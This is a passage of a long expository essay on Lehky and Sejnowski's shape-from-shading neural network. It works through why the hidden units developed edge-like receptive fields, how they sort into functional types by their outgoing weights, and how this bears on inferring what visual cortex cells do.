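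Hougen and Ahuja later took a different approach to these problems in *Shape from Appearance*. Their system learned the relation between shading and shape from photographs of real objects, so they didn't have to assume a rule for how surfaces reflect light. They had no correct answers to train on, so they used rough ones from a stereo program, which estimates depth by matching two pictures taken from slightly different positions. The system trained on images of a ridged surface and then reconstructed a clay cherub's face that was not in its training images. Hougen and Ahuja stressed that it was more accurate than the stereo program that supplied its training examples, and they named this as the difference between their approach and Lehky and Sejnowski's. They showed the reconstructed faces but left measuring the improvement precisely to later work.

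*Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* describes a neural model that is closer to the original network. Both process each small patch separately, without information about the lighting. But the newer model's designers built some of the geometry into its structure, so that turning or shifting the image turns or shifts the output to match. Lehky and Sejnowski's network had to learn this from examples of surfaces in many orientations and positions. The newer model produces a single number describing the curvature of each patch, and its designers applied it to many overlapping patches at once. The resulting curvature map is quite stable when the lighting changes.

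### What the designers did not claim

Sejnowski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of brain model. A realistic model includes as much cellular detail as possible, at the risk of becoming as hard to understand as the brain itself. A simplifying model leaves out most of the detail to isolate a principle. They class layered networks like Lehky and Sejnowski's as simplifying models.

Sejnowski and Lehky listed much of what the network left out. The visual system has feedback loops and sideways connections, and each of its neurons is itself a complicated device. People also judge shape from outlines and other cues, so the network corresponds at best to a small part of a larger system. They also noted that no one had yet found cells in the cortex that respond specifically to curvature, which the output units were supposed to represent. They thought a model at this stage was good if it suggested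 promising experiments, even if its details later turned out to be wrong.

Churchland and Sejnowski say that they used the training procedure "simply as a design tool" for finding out whether some network could do the task, not as a theory of how the brain learns. Taken literally, back-propagation is implausible in a brain, because error signals would have to travel backwards along the same fibre that carried the original signal forwards. They suggested, without evidence, that separate feedback connections might do an equivalent job.

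This defence is reasonable, because a set of weights that solves the problem is a solution however one finds it. But a design tool shows only that one arrangement works, and the brain may use another. Churchland and Sejnowski also left open whether results from a few hundred units would apply to a cortical column, a small block of cortex that they estimated to contain about 200,000 neurons.

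## Why the hidden units looked like edge-detecting cells

Most of the hidden units developed oriented receptive fields. Their excitatory and inhibitory weights formed long lobes side by side, like the zones of a simple cell. A few units had round fields with no preferred orientation, and some had irregular ones. Similar patterns appeared each time Sejnowski and Lehky repeated the training from new random weights, although the details varied.

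The designers' choice of input units helped to produce these fields. Suppose a hidden unit receives equal excitatory weights from a long horizontal row of on-centre units. Adding up their round fields gives the hidden unit a field that depends on the height *y* above or below the row. Leaving aside the overall scale, it is

(1 − y²/σ²) e^(−y²/2σ²)

where σ is the width of the input fields. The value is positive in a strip of width 2σ and negative on both sides of it, so the unit has an excitatory strip with two inhibitory flanks. This is the wiring that Hubel and Wiesel proposed for simple cells. The flanks come free with the centre-surround inputs. Training only had to line the weights up in rows, but that still needs explaining, because neither the round input fields nor the hexagonal grid favours long strips.

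### Testing the network with bars of light

Sejnowski and Lehky examined the trained network as a physiologist would examine the cortex, by presenting bars of light and varying their position, orientation, width and length. The hidden units had separate excitatory and inhibitory zones, as simple cells do.

The output units behaved more like complex cells. Lehky and Sejnowski reported in 1990 that the output units' receptive fields were 1.5 to 2 times as broad as the hidden units' and harder to map. All the output units were tuned to orientation, but a bar at the best orientation produced much the same response wherever it lay in the field.

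Sejnowski and Lehky traced this to hidden units that shared an orientation but had their zones in different places. For example, suppose two such units both excite an output unit. A bar in one position adds 4 to the first unit's total input and subtracts 4 from the second's, and a bar in a neighbouring position does the reverse. If both units have a bias of −3, each has an activity of about 0.05 with no bar, 0.73 when the bar excites it and 0.001 when the bar inhibits it. Their activities add up to about 0.73 for either bar position and about 0.1 with no bar. This works because the sigmoid keeps an inhibited unit's activity from falling below zero and cancelling the other's. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a similar convergence of simple cells to explain complex cells.

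Some output units were also end-stopped. The 1987 chapter describes this effect as strong.

A physiologist who tested such an output unit in the cortex with bars would have classified it as a complex cell, perhaps an end-stopped one, with no reason to think of curvature. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk about the primary visual cortex (V1), Olshausen (2004) similarly asked whether the simple, complex and hypercomplex classes exist in the brain or result from stimulating neurons with bars of light. Experimenters have to choose which stimuli to use because even an image of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰.

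The units responded more strongly to bars than to the curved surfaces they had been trained on, as expected from their input filters. If a bright bar of width 2σ crosses the middle of an on-centre field on a black background, multiplying the filter by the image and summing gives a response of about 1.52σ². The centre of a gently curved surface gives about πσ⁴Lz(k₁² + k₂²). If both curvatures are 0.2/σ, so that the slope changes by 0.2 over a distance of σ, and Lz is 2/3, the response to the bar is about nine times as strong. A search for the stimulus that produces the strongest response would therefore find a bar.

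Sejnowski and Lehky noted that most cells in the visual cortex respond best to bars and edges, even though object boundaries are rare in images. They pointed out that the same cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and to gradual changes of brightness. In the network, these weaker responses carried all the information about the surface, so they may be useful in the cortex too.

### Why shading favours such fields

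Lehky and Sejnowski found the fields by training the network rather than by deriving them. The calculation below, which is not theirs, illustrates why the task favours these fields.

It starts from the brightness formula for a matte paraboloid with its principal directions along *x* and *y*. When the slopes are gentle, 1/√(1 + s) is close to 1 − s/2, and keeping terms up to third order gives

brightness ≈ (Lz + Lx·k₁x + Ly·k₂y) × (1 − ½(k₁²x² + k₂²y²))

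Applying the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives along *x* and *y*, removes the constant and the two linear terms. With the sign reversed, because an on-centre unit responds to a local peak of brightness, this gives the expression already used for the on-centre responses:

Lz(k₁² + k₂²) + Lx·k₁(3k₁² + k₂²)x + Ly·k₂(k₁² + 3k₂²)y

So the on-centre units have an average level of activity, plus a tilt from left to right and a tilt from bottom to top.

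A hidden unit that weights every on-centre unit in a round area equally responds only to their average activity, which is the same for a bump and a dent. To detect the vertical tilt, a unit needs excitatory weights from the on-centre units in the upper half of its field and inhibitory weights from those in the lower half. Such a field is odd-symmetric, meaning its two halves mirror each other with opposite signs.

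For a bump with curvatures of 2 and 1, lit from above from the direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), the formula gives an on-centre activity of 3.57 at 0.1 above the centre and 3.10 at 0.1 below it. For a dent with curvatures of −2 and −1 under the same light, the two values swap. Subtracting the activity below the centre from the activity above it gives about +0.47 for the bump and −0.47 for the dent.

A hidden unit that does this subtraction can help separate convex surfaces from concave ones. Its receptive field has a bright zone above a dark zone. If a physiologist tested it with simple patterns, it would respond most strongly to a horizontal edge, light above and dark below.

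Taking the expansion one order further accounts for fields with three lobes. At fourth order, the on-centre activity changes by

−(3/2)Lz [k₁²(3k₁² + k₂²)x² + k₂²(k₁² + 3k₂²)y²]

With curvatures of 2 and 1, activity falls off about seven times as fast along *x*, the direction of larger curvature, as along *y*. The most active on-centre units therefore form a strip along the direction of smaller curvature. A hidden unit with an excitatory strip and two inhibitory flanks responds most when its strip lines up with this one, so it can indicate the surface's orientation. Lx and Ly do not appear in the expression, so light from the left has the same effect as light from the right.

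The expansion works only for gentle slopes. At x = 0.1, y = 0.1 on the bump, the third-order formula gives a brightness of 0.8125, close to the exact value of 0.8132. At x = 0.5, y = 0.5, it gives 0.56, but the exact value is 1. The expansion also fails where a surface turns away from the light.

Another difficulty is that the training surfaces were turned and shifted. If the bump is turned by 30° and the light comes from (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3), the vertical tilt is about −1.6 instead of 2.3. A single horizontal odd-symmetric field would then indicate a dent, even though the light is still above and the surface is still convex, because the horizontal part of the light produces a vertical tilt on the turned surface. Shifting the surface causes a similar problem. If the centre of a dent lies slightly above the middle of the field, the upper on-centre units can be more active than the lower ones,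 as they are for a bump.

One field is therefore not enough. The network has to combine the tilt with information about the surface's orientation and position, which is a reason to expect many fields with different orientations and phases. This may also partly explain why the network without hidden units performed less well.

Holtmann-Rice, Kunsberg and Zucker (2017) generalized this kind of analysis in *Tensors, Differential Geometry and Statistical Shading Analysis*. They calculated the statistics of an image's derivatives when the light can come from many directions, to find when the derivatives do not change with the lighting. They also used expansions of this type to find the polynomial surfaces that fit a given patch under any light.

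### Oriented filters by calculation

Alex Pentland arrived at oriented filters for shading without training a network. His argument, which he presented as a theory of the brain in *A Possible Neural Mechanism for Computing Shape from Shading* (1989), starts from light that strikes the surface obliquely. If *p* and *q* are the slopes of the surface along *x* and *y*, the brightness is then roughly

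Lz − Lx·p − Ly·q

This is a weighted sum of the slopes. In *Linear Shape From Shading* (1990), Pentland estimated that for a matte surface, when the light is more than 45° away from the viewer's direction, the approximation is accurate to within 10 per cent for slopes between −0.2 and 0.2, the typical range for mountains in aerial photographs. When the light is more than 75° away, it holds for slopes between −1 and 1. It breaks down when the light comes from near the viewer, and Pentland (1988) put the limit at roughly 30°.

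Any surface can be broken down into ripples of different frequencies and orientations. A ripple with amplitude *a* and frequency *f* has height a·cos(2πfx) and slope −2πfa·sin(2πfx), so its brightness varies by Lx·2πfa·sin(2πfx). The image ripple has the same frequency as the surface ripple but is shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and its strength depends on *f* and the direction of the light as well as on *a*.

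Recovering the surface means undoing those changes. Pentland's mechanism starts with pairs of filters, each pair tuned to one orientation and frequency, with one filter in sine phase (odd-symmetric) and the other in cosine phase (even-symmetric). It swaps the outputs of each pair, which shifts the ripple by a quarter of a cycle, and divides each output by the filter's frequency. It then evens out the average responses at different orientations, because light from one side exaggerates some ripples and weakens others. Finally, it passes the results through a second, identical set of filters, which add up the ripples to rebuild the surface.

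In this scheme, a filter responds to one pattern in the image and adds a different pattern to the estimated surface. A filter that responds to a light-dark edge, for example, adds a ridge or a trough. The shape of its receptive field alone would not reveal this.

Pentland tested the method on a computer-generated rough surface, and the standard deviation of the errors was about 5 per cent of the surface's own. The method also recovered recognisable shapes from photographs, including photographs of a plaster cast of a nickel and of a shiny new nickel. On a photograph of a carved ram's head, it produced false bulges where dirt had darkened the stone. Changes in reflectance had also caused errors in Lehky and Sejnowski's network.

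Oriented filters proved useful in both Pentland's model and the network, although the two use different parts of the shading. On a paraboloid, the linear terms that Pentland relied on produce a steady ramp of brightness, which centre-surround units do not respond to. The network's input layer therefore removed the signal that Pentland's method uses and kept the higher-order terms that his method leaves out.

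This agreement should not count as two independent discoveries of the cortical design, because Pentland made his filters local to match early visual cells. The mathematics of ripples requires the filters to be tuned to orientation, frequency and phase, but they could extend across the whole image. His calculation shows that cells of the known type could recover shape from shading, but not that they are necessary for it.

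Pentland reported in *Shape Information from Shading* (1988) that a mechanism that recovers shape from shading can also extract a good deal of shape from line drawings, which contain no shading. If cells in the brain work this way, they could respond strongly to lines and still help recover shape from shading.

### Similar fields without a shape task

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, produced fields like those of simple cells with a different kind of training. Their model only had to describe photographs of natural scenes economically, and they gave it no information about surfaces or lighting.

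The model describes a small patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I is the brightness, each φᵢ is a pattern that the model learns, and aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. Training reduces the sum of the squared difference between the patch and its description and a penalty that favours sparse descriptions, in which most of the amounts are close to zero. One version of the penalty adds up log(1 + aᵢ²). With natural logarithms, two amounts of 1 give a penalty of 1.39, while a single amount of √2 gives 1.10, although the sum of the squares is 2 in both cases.

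Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten landscape photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns were local, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and responded to a frequency range of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5. When the researchers mapped the units' responses with small spots of light, the receptive fields looked much like the learned patterns.

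A sparse-coding model with no shape task produces similar receptive fields, so the shading network's resemblance to the cortex is weaker evidence about what simple cells do. If only a shading task produced these fields, finding them in the cortex would suggest that simple cells help compute shape from shading. Sparse coding strengthens Lehky and Sejnowski's narrower conclusion that a receptive field alone does not reveal a unit's function, because the same kind of field appears both in units that help describe the image and in hidden units that help describe the surface shown in it.

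Each model also lacks something the other has. The shading network developed its fields without any lines or edges in its training images, whereas Olshausen and Field attributed their result to local, oriented structures in natural scenes. In tests on artificial images, their method learned single pixels from images of scattered pixels and whole gratings from images of gratings. The shading network's output units resembled complex cells, but Olshausen and Field acknowledged that their model did not account for the complex properties of cells at later stages.

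Olshausen and Field also examined the principal components of natural images, the patterns that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first few look oriented, but only because each combines a small number of low frequencies. Random noise with the same mixture of frequencies contains no lines or edges, yet its components look identical, so fields can look oriented even when the images have no edges.

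Something similar may have happened in the shading network. Each step of back-propagation changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by a multiple of the input activity, so the learned part of those weights is a weighted sum of the input patterns from the training images. Smooth paraboloids produce smooth input patterns with few peaks and troughs, so sums of these patterns will often have a few broad lobes, whatever the network is trained to output. One could test this by training the same network on the same images to output the direction of the light instead of the curvature. If it developed the same receptive fields, the curvature task could not be the main reason for them.

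### Does the cortex use shading in this way?

Lehky and Sejnowski's model led to the prediction that some end-stopped complex cells are sensitive to the curvature of a shaded surface and remain so when the direction of the light changes. Sejnowski and Lehky had already suggested testing cortical cells with curved surfaces like those in the training set.

Studies of perception support the idea that oriented cells could contribute to seeing shape. The markings on a textured surface look compressed where the surface slants away from the viewer, which changes the orientations in the image. *Estimation of 3D shape from image orientations* (Fleming et al., 2011) explains how populations of cells tuned to different orientations and spatial frequencies, like those in the primary visual cortex, could extract this information. The account concerns texture, so it does not establish that the same cells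 use shading, but it does give them a role in seeing surfaces as well as boundaries.

Zucker (2014), in *Stereo, Shading, and Surfaces*, proposed a broader role for cells that respond to a line at a particular angle. Such a cell can be thought of as giving the local direction of a curve, which may be an object's outline or one of the lines of equal brightness that form a smooth pattern of directions inside a shaded region. Long-range connections between cells, which Zucker calls projective fields, could then be used to check whether neighbouring directions fit together. These connections are within the primary visual cortex, whereas the shading network had no sideways connections.

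The most direct recordings of responses to shaded shapes come from area V4, a later stage of visual processing. Arcizet, Jouffrais and Girard (2009), in *Coding of shape from shading in area V4 of the macaque monkey*, showed two awake monkeys pictures of eight randomly deformed spheres, each lit from above, below, the left and the right. Of the 119 cells they analysed, all of which responded to the pictures, 45 per cent were affected by the shape and 55 per cent by the direction of light. In 38 per cent, the effect of the shape depended on the direction of light.

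Most of the effects were modest. Arcizet and colleagues calculated an index for each cell by dividing the difference between its highest and lowest responses by their sum. The median was 0.30 for shape and 0.31 for the direction of the light. A cell with an index of 0.30 for shape responded a little under twice as strongly to its best shape as to its worst. Cells that were more selective for shape also tended to be more selective for the direction of the light. An output unit that worked perfectly in Lehky and Sejnowski's network would be selective only for shape, because its response should not change with the light.

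Arcizet and colleagues also needed controls that looked flat, since a cell might respond to patches of light and dark regardless of depth. They made some by rearranging pieces or pixels of each picture, and others by reducing it to two levels of grey. About 78 per cent of the cells responded differently to the shaded shapes and the controls, but the shaded shapes did not consistently produce the stronger response. The two kinds of picture were easier to tell apart from the responses of the whole population than from those of single cells. This fits a distributed representation, but one would also expect it if the cells responded to differences in the patterns of light and dark. The researchers recognised that no single control can look flat and keep all the simpler visual properties of a shaded picture.

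The results on lighting do not clearly match the network's assumption of light from above. Earlier recordings by Hanazawa and colleagues found V4 cells selective for the orientation of shading, with a bias towards the vertical, but Arcizet and colleagues found no preference for vertical light. Arcizet's group also did not test the prediction about end-stopped complex cells, because they did not select cells by those properties or vary curvature separately from everything else.

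Later work gave stronger evidence that V4 represents solid shape. In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath and colleagues (2021) recorded from awake monkeys and found that roughly half of the V4 neurons responded more strongly to solid shapes than to flat ones, and were more sharply tuned to them. The pictures conveyed depth through shading and other cues, such as highlights, reflections and differences between the two eyes' views, so the result concerns solid shape in general, not only shape conveyed by shading.

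In a related imaging experiment, *Clustering of 3D and 2D Shape Information in Area V4*, Nielsen (2019) compared shaded solid objects shaped like a C or a V with flat silhouettes that had exactly the same outlines. Neurons tuned to solid shape and neurons tuned to flat shape formed separate clusters in V4, which the shared outlines cannot explain. But Nielsen points out that the outlines marked where the surface curved out of sight in the solid objects and where a flat shape ended in the silhouettes. Lehky and Sejnowski's images had no outlines of either kind.

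V4 neurons also carry information that could help separate boundaries from gradual shading. Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018), in *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, found neurons tuned both to an object's shape and to how blurred its boundary was. Differences in size, brightness or curvature did not explain the tuning to blur. This later stage of vision may thus preserve a distinction that is hard to make from one simple cell's response, since a strong but gradual change in brightness and a faint sharp edge can excite the cell equally.

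The evidence for shading in particular is thinner further along the same pathway. *The Extraction of Depth Structure from Shading and Texture* (2009), a brain-imaging study of macaques, describes earlier recordings from area TE in which single neurons signalled the three-dimensional shape of surfaces. Those experiments always combined shading with texture and differences between the eyes' views, so shading's own contribution was unclear. An earlier imaging study in humans found only one region that responded selectively to shape from shading compared with a range of flat controls.

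Newer models show that local shading can provide more robust information than Lehky and Sejnowski's network extracted. The curvature map in *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* stays quite stable when the lighting varies across the surface, and also when the surface's markings change, which was the original network's worst case. This is evidence of what a calculation on small patches can achieve, but the brain may use a different one.

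People's judgements also seem to follow curvature more closely than brightness. Norman and Todd (2025), in *Qualitative shape from shading*, asked observers to mark the ridges and valleys of shaded surfaces, or the boundaries of bumps. The marks corresponded closely to local maxima and minima of curvature, and they changed little when the lighting changed. The brightest and darkest places in the image predicted the ridges and valleys much less well. So people recover something like the quantity the network was trained to output, although this experiment cannot identify the cells responsible.

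The brain probably also uses more than a single pass from input to output to work out shape from shading. Matthews, Mills and Sapir (2025), in *Three-dimensional shape from shading is modulated by top-down attention*, recorded the brain's electrical responses at the scalp and found that attention influences the process, although early research had suggested that it happens quickly and without attention. Lehky and Sejnowski's network had no connections that could carry such an influence.

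## What the hidden units' outgoing connections showed

Many of the hidden units had similar oriented receptive fields but very different outgoing weights. Sejnowski and colleagues describe two kinds of unit that a physiologist testing them with bars of light would have classed together as simple cells. One kind gave the output layer information about the surface's orientation, and the other about whether the surface was convex. The researchers could tell them apart because they had chosen what each output unit represented.

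### Reading the 24 weights

Sejnowski and Lehky drew each hidden unit's 24 outgoing weights in the same arrangement as the output layer. The columns represent orientations, and the smaller curvature (convex, then concave) is above the larger one. The grid therefore shows how an active hidden unit changes the network's description of the surface.

In their 1990 paper, Lehky and Sejnowski sorted the hidden units into three types by the pattern in this grid:

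- In type 1 units, the weights change from column to column but are much the same down each column. These units affect the orientation that the output layer represents and make little difference to the curvatures.
- In type 2 units, alternate rows are alike. The two convex rows have one sign and the two concave rows have the other, whatever the column, so these units help to separate bumps from dents.
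- In type 3 units, adjacent rows are alike. The two rows for the smaller curvature have one sign and the two rows for the larger curvature have the other, so these units affect the relative size of the two curvatures.

Here is an invented, idealised example of each type. The six type 1 weights are for the columns from 0° to 150°.

| Output row | Type 1: orientation | Type 2: convexity | Type 3: relative size |
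|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller curvature, convex | 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 | 1 in every column | −1 in every column |
| Smaller curvature, concave | 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 | −1 in every column | −1 in every column |
| Larger curvature, convex | 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 | 1 in every column | 1 in every column |
| Larger curvature, concave | 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 | −1 in every column | 1 in every column |

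These units describe a surface only in combination. Suppose all three have an activity of 1, every output unit has a bias of −5, the type 1 weights are three times their values in the table, and the type 2 weights are twice theirs. In the 30° column, the output unit for a larger convex curvature has a total input of −5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 1, which the sigmoid converts to an activity of 0.73. The unit for a smaller convex curvature has a total of −1 and an activity of 0.27, and the unit for a larger concave curvature has a total of −3 and an activity of 0.05. In the 120° column, even the unit for a larger convex curvature has a total of −5 and an activity of 0.01. Together, the outputs describe a convex surface with its larger curvature at about 30°.

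The type 3 unit in this example also excites the output units for a larger concave curvature, although the surface is convex. This has little effect, because the type 2 unit keeps those output units near zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat.

It is a slight simplification to say that type 3 units deal with the relative size of the two curvatures. The output units for the smaller and the larger curvature all respond most to the same value, 8 per degree, so a type 3 unit changes the balance between two sets of activities rather than between two curvatures. For a surface with curvatures of 4.2 and 10.8, the output units for the larger curvature should be more active than those for the smaller. For curvatures of 8 and 20, they should be much less active, and a unit that excites the larger-curvature rows would push the output in the wrong direction.

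### Two classes or three types

The trained units were less tidy than the idealised ones. In 1987, Sejnowski and Lehky described two broad classes, one that distinguished between orientations and one that distinguished between curvatures. Hardly any units did both. They gave one example of each class from their diagram of the 27 hidden units. The unit in the bottom left corner strongly preferred certain orientations but had little preference for curvature. The unit in the bottom right corner strongly inhibited the outputs for convex curvatures and had little preference among orientations.

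They then described a few more units with round receptive fields and outgoing weights that separated the larger curvature from the smaller. A page later, the same chapter refers to "the same three types of units". By September 1988, Sejnowski and colleagues had numbered the types 1 to 3, and the 1990 paper kept that division. So going from two classes to three types sorted the same kinds of unit more finely and was not a new result.

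A smaller network with 12 hidden units developed a similar mixture. According to *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, eight units mainly provided information about direction, and the other four dealt with the signs and sizes of the curvatures. Churchland and Sejnowski called one of these four a convexity detector and two elongation filters, names that fit types 2 and 3. They gave the fourth no more specific label. The larger network needed about 20 hidden units to perform best, so the division into types appeared even in a network with no units to spare.

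Lehky and Sejnowski sorted the units by hand, and in some runs the types blurred into one another, so it is safer to treat the three types as common patterns than as sharply separate kinds. People who sort by eye may also find the categories they expect, so it is important to test the sorting against something other than the outgoing weights.

### The round receptive fields of type 3

The shape of a type 3 unit's receptive field offers one such test. A unit with a perfectly round field responds the same way when the surface is rotated about the field's centre, so it cannot indicate orientation. It also cannot distinguish a bump from a dent centred in the field, because the tilt in on-centre activity that separates them cancels out. Of the three distinctions the hidden units made, such a unit could indicate only the size of the curvatures.

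The expansion used above to explain the oriented fields suggests how a round field could help with this, although Lehky and Sejnowski did not make the calculation. At the centre of a gently curved surface, the on-centre activity is proportional to Lz(k₁² + k₂²). On a ring at distance ρ from the centre, the average activity is lower by about

(3/4)Lzρ²(3k₁⁴ + 2k₁²k₂² + 3k₂⁴)

Under the same light, an elongated surface with curvatures of 2 and 1 produces the same activity at the centre as a round bump with a curvature of about 1.58 in every direction, because the squares of the curvatures add up to 5 in both cases. But the last bracket is 59 for the elongated surface and 50 for the bump, so activity falls off 18 per cent faster on the elongated surface. A hidden unit with excitatory weights in the middle of its field and inhibitory weights around them would respond more strongly to the elongated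 surface.

The same unit would also respond more strongly to a round bump that was more sharply curved, or to the same surface under light from nearer the viewer. A single weighted sum cannot isolate the ratio between the curvatures, so the interpretation of type 3 is the least secure of the three. Sejnowski and Lehky write only that the round unit "appears to contain information" about the ratio.

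### Response histograms

For the 1990 paper, Lehky and Sejnowski also drew a histogram for each hidden unit, showing how often it reached each level of activity across images. The histograms had one peak for types 1 and 3 and two peaks for type 2, so type 2 units behaved more like switches that were usually either on or off. Lehky and Sejnowski called types 1 and 3 "parameter filters" and type 2 "feature detectors".

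The histograms are useful evidence because they depend on a unit's responses and not on its outgoing weights. They support separating the convexity units from the rest, but they do not distinguish type 1 from type 3, since both had one peak.

The training images may also partly explain the two peaks. Orientation and the ratio between the curvatures varied continuously, but there were no saddles, so every surface was either convex or concave. A type 2 unit had to separate two groups of surfaces with only very flat ones between them. If the training set had included saddles, convexity would not have been a yes-or-no property, and the histograms might have looked different.

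### Removing one unit at a time

Lehky and Sejnowski used ablation to test what single hidden units contributed. They removed a unit from the trained network and measured the correlation between the network's output and the correct output, which was about 0.9 before the removal. Removing a type 1 or type 3 unit lowered the correlation by 0.03 on average, to about 0.87. Removing a type 2 unit lowered it by 0.16, to about 0.74.

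The distinction between filters and detectors may explain the gap. Several filters with overlapping preferences represent a quantity together, so if one is removed, the others still give a good estimate. A detector makes a decision that the rest of the network may be unable to make. In the worked example, removing the type 2 unit makes each convex output equal to the concave output below it, so the network no longer indicates the sign of the curvature.

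But the measure of performance also matters, because the correlation depends more on some kinds of information than others. The table below shows what the correlation would be if an otherwise perfect output lacked one kind of information entirely. The calculation uses the surface with curvatures of 4.2 and 10.8 and the same tuning formula as before.

| Missing information | Output | Correlation |
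|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the curvatures | Both curvatures treated as equal | 0.94 |
| Convex or concave | Convex and concave rows equally active | 0.63 |
| Orientation | All six columns equally active | 0.51 |

For this surface, losing all information about orientation would lower the score more than leaving the sign undecided. Orientation therefore matters to the score, and removing one type 1 unit probably has little effect because many units represent orientation, as eight of the 12 did in the smaller network. A loss of 0.03 is about what an orientation error of 6° would produce.

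Type 3 units had an equally small effect, but probably for a different reason. For this surface, the score barely depends on relative size, so a type 3 unit could be essential for telling an elongated bump from a round one and still hardly change the score. The effect would be larger for very elongated surfaces, but the average still understates how much these units contribute to measuring curvature, the network's stated task.

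Getting the sign wrong gives a correlation of about −0.2, which is worse than leaving the sign undecided. If the score is an average over images, sign errors in roughly one more image in seven would lower it by about 0.16. The ablation results are therefore consistent with the functions that Lehky and Sejnowski inferred from the outgoing weights. A more direct test would score orientation, sign and relative size separately. If the inferred functions are right, removing a type 1 unit should mainly increase orientation errors, and removing a type 2 unit should mainly increase sign errors.

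### Other starting weights and other wiring

In every training run, Sejnowski and Lehky found the same three types of hidden unit by looking at the units' connections to the output units. The number of hidden units that developed no pattern varied from run to run.

The training rule helps explain why some units died. The errors that change a unit's incoming weights reach it through its outgoing weights, which make up its projective field. If other units reduce most of the error while those outgoing weights are still small, little of the remaining error reaches the unit, so its incoming weights hardly change and it has little chance to develop a receptive field.

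Some runs produced weights that were the negatives of those in other runs. This difference is less important than it looks, because reversing the signs of all of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights does not change the network's output if the biases change to match.

Lehky and Sejnowski also tried a version in which some of the connections could only excite, and the network developed similarly. Their paper is inconsistent about which connections they restricted, which affects what the result means. If they restricted the connections from the input layer, the result is not very surprising, because an excitatory weight from an off-centre unit can largely replace an inhibitory weight from the on-centre unit at the same point. Restricting the outgoing connections would be a harder test, because the idealised type 2 unit excites the convex outputs and inhibits the concave ones. Without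 inhibition, the network would need to divide that job between units or leave part of it to the output layer's biases.

The three types appeared in repeated runs, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one set of starting weights. But every run used an output layer with orientation in its columns and curvature in its rows. The types closely follow this layout, so they recurred partly because the designers encoded the output the same way each time.

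### Units that work together

Some units had irregular receptive fields and did not fit the scheme. Sejnowski and Lehky also warned that combinations of units might provide information not apparent from single units.

Suppose unit A excites the 30° column and the convex rows, while unit B excites the 30° column and inhibits the convex rows by the same amount. When both are active, their effects on the convex rows cancel, leaving only the orientation signal. When only A is active, the output shifts towards a convex surface at 30°. The pair can therefore provide information about both orientation and convexity, though neither unit is a clear example of type 1 or type 2. Training only reduces the output error and doesn't require each unit to have a single, easily named function.

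*Neural Representation and Neural Computation* describes an analysis of a version of NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, with 80 hidden units. The researchers calculated the average activity of every hidden unit for each of 79 correspondences between a letter and a sound, such as the letter *c* pronounced as in "cat". Typically, about 15 units were highly active for each correspondence and the rest were nearly silent. Each unit took part in several correspondences, so no unit represented just one.

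The researchers then grouped the correspondences that produced similar patterns of activity across all 80 units. Vowels separated from consonants in every network they analysed. The vowel correspondences grouped by letter. The consonants grouped more by sound, so /p/ and /b/ were close together, but the arrangement of the consonants varied more between networks.

In NETtalk, individual units differed greatly between networks trained from different starting weights, even though the networks performed about equally well. The stable organisation was in groups of units, whereas in the shape-from-shading network much of the organisation was visible in single units, perhaps because the output layer represented only a few separate quantities.

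The NETtalk analysis grouped inputs by the hidden activity they produced, so it described what the units responded to together but left out their outgoing weights. To describe the units' joint effect on the output, one would multiply each hidden unit's outgoing weights by its activity for a given input and add up the results, as in the worked example above. The sum can be clear even when the individual grids are not, but it applies to only one input at a time, and a different image may activate a different combination of units.

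## Why a unit's responses do not reveal its function

In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Churchland and Sejnowski conclude that what they call the receptive-field-to-function inference rule is "untenable". Under this rule, if a cell responds best to X, its function is to detect X. The edge-detector reading of visual cortex follows this rule.

They found the rule intuitively very plausible, and they thought research should begin with areas like the visual cortex, where physiologists had already recorded so much. But they objected that the same responses are compatible with many different functions. Showing this concretely requires a case in which we know both what a unit responds to and what it does. Nobody independently knew what a simple cell does, but the shading network's designers had chosen its task.

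The argument that Churchland and Sejnowski draw from the network, together with Lehky and Sejnowski's sorting of the hidden units in 1990, has six steps:

1. Most of the network's hidden units respond best to bars and edges, as simple cells do.
2. These units contribute information about the curvature and orientation of a surface. None of them has the function of detecting an object's boundary.
3. So a unit can respond best to edges without having the function of detecting boundaries.
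4. The responses of simple cells therefore do not establish that simple cells detect boundaries.
5. Hidden units with similar receptive fields make different contributions, and the difference lies in their outgoing weights.
6. To find a unit's function, one must therefore examine its outgoing connections as well as its receptive field.

Step 1 depends on the tests with bars of light. Step 2 depends on how Lehky and Sejnowski built the network, including what they decided each output unit represents. Steps 3 and 4 need only one clear counterexample. Step 6 implies that outgoing connections are necessary for identifying a function, but not that they are sufficient.

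### Many oriented cells, few boundaries

Churchland and Sejnowski also had an argument that does not depend on the network. The cortex has many oriented cells, but a typical image has few object boundaries. If the only function of these cells were to detect boundaries, just a small fraction of them would carry useful information about any one image, which Churchland and Sejnowski thought wasteful.

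Most boundary detectors would be nearly silent for any one image, because a boundary can appear anywhere and at any angle. Suppose the brain had one detector for each of 18 orientations, 10° apart, at each of 1,000 positions, making 18,000 detectors. An outline that crossed 100 of the positions would strongly activate about 100 detectors, or 0.6 per cent. The others would still be needed for other images. A detector's silence is also informative, because it indicates that there is no boundary at that place and angle. Olshausen and Field trained their model of natural images partly to keep most units nearly silent.

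So the rarity of boundaries is only weak evidence against the idea that the cells detect boundaries, but it is a reason to ask whether the brain also uses their weaker responses to shading and texture.

### Two units with identical responses

The trained hidden units had similar but not identical receptive fields, so a more careful physiologist might have told them apart by their responses. This would be impossible in an invented example where the units' receptive fields are identical.

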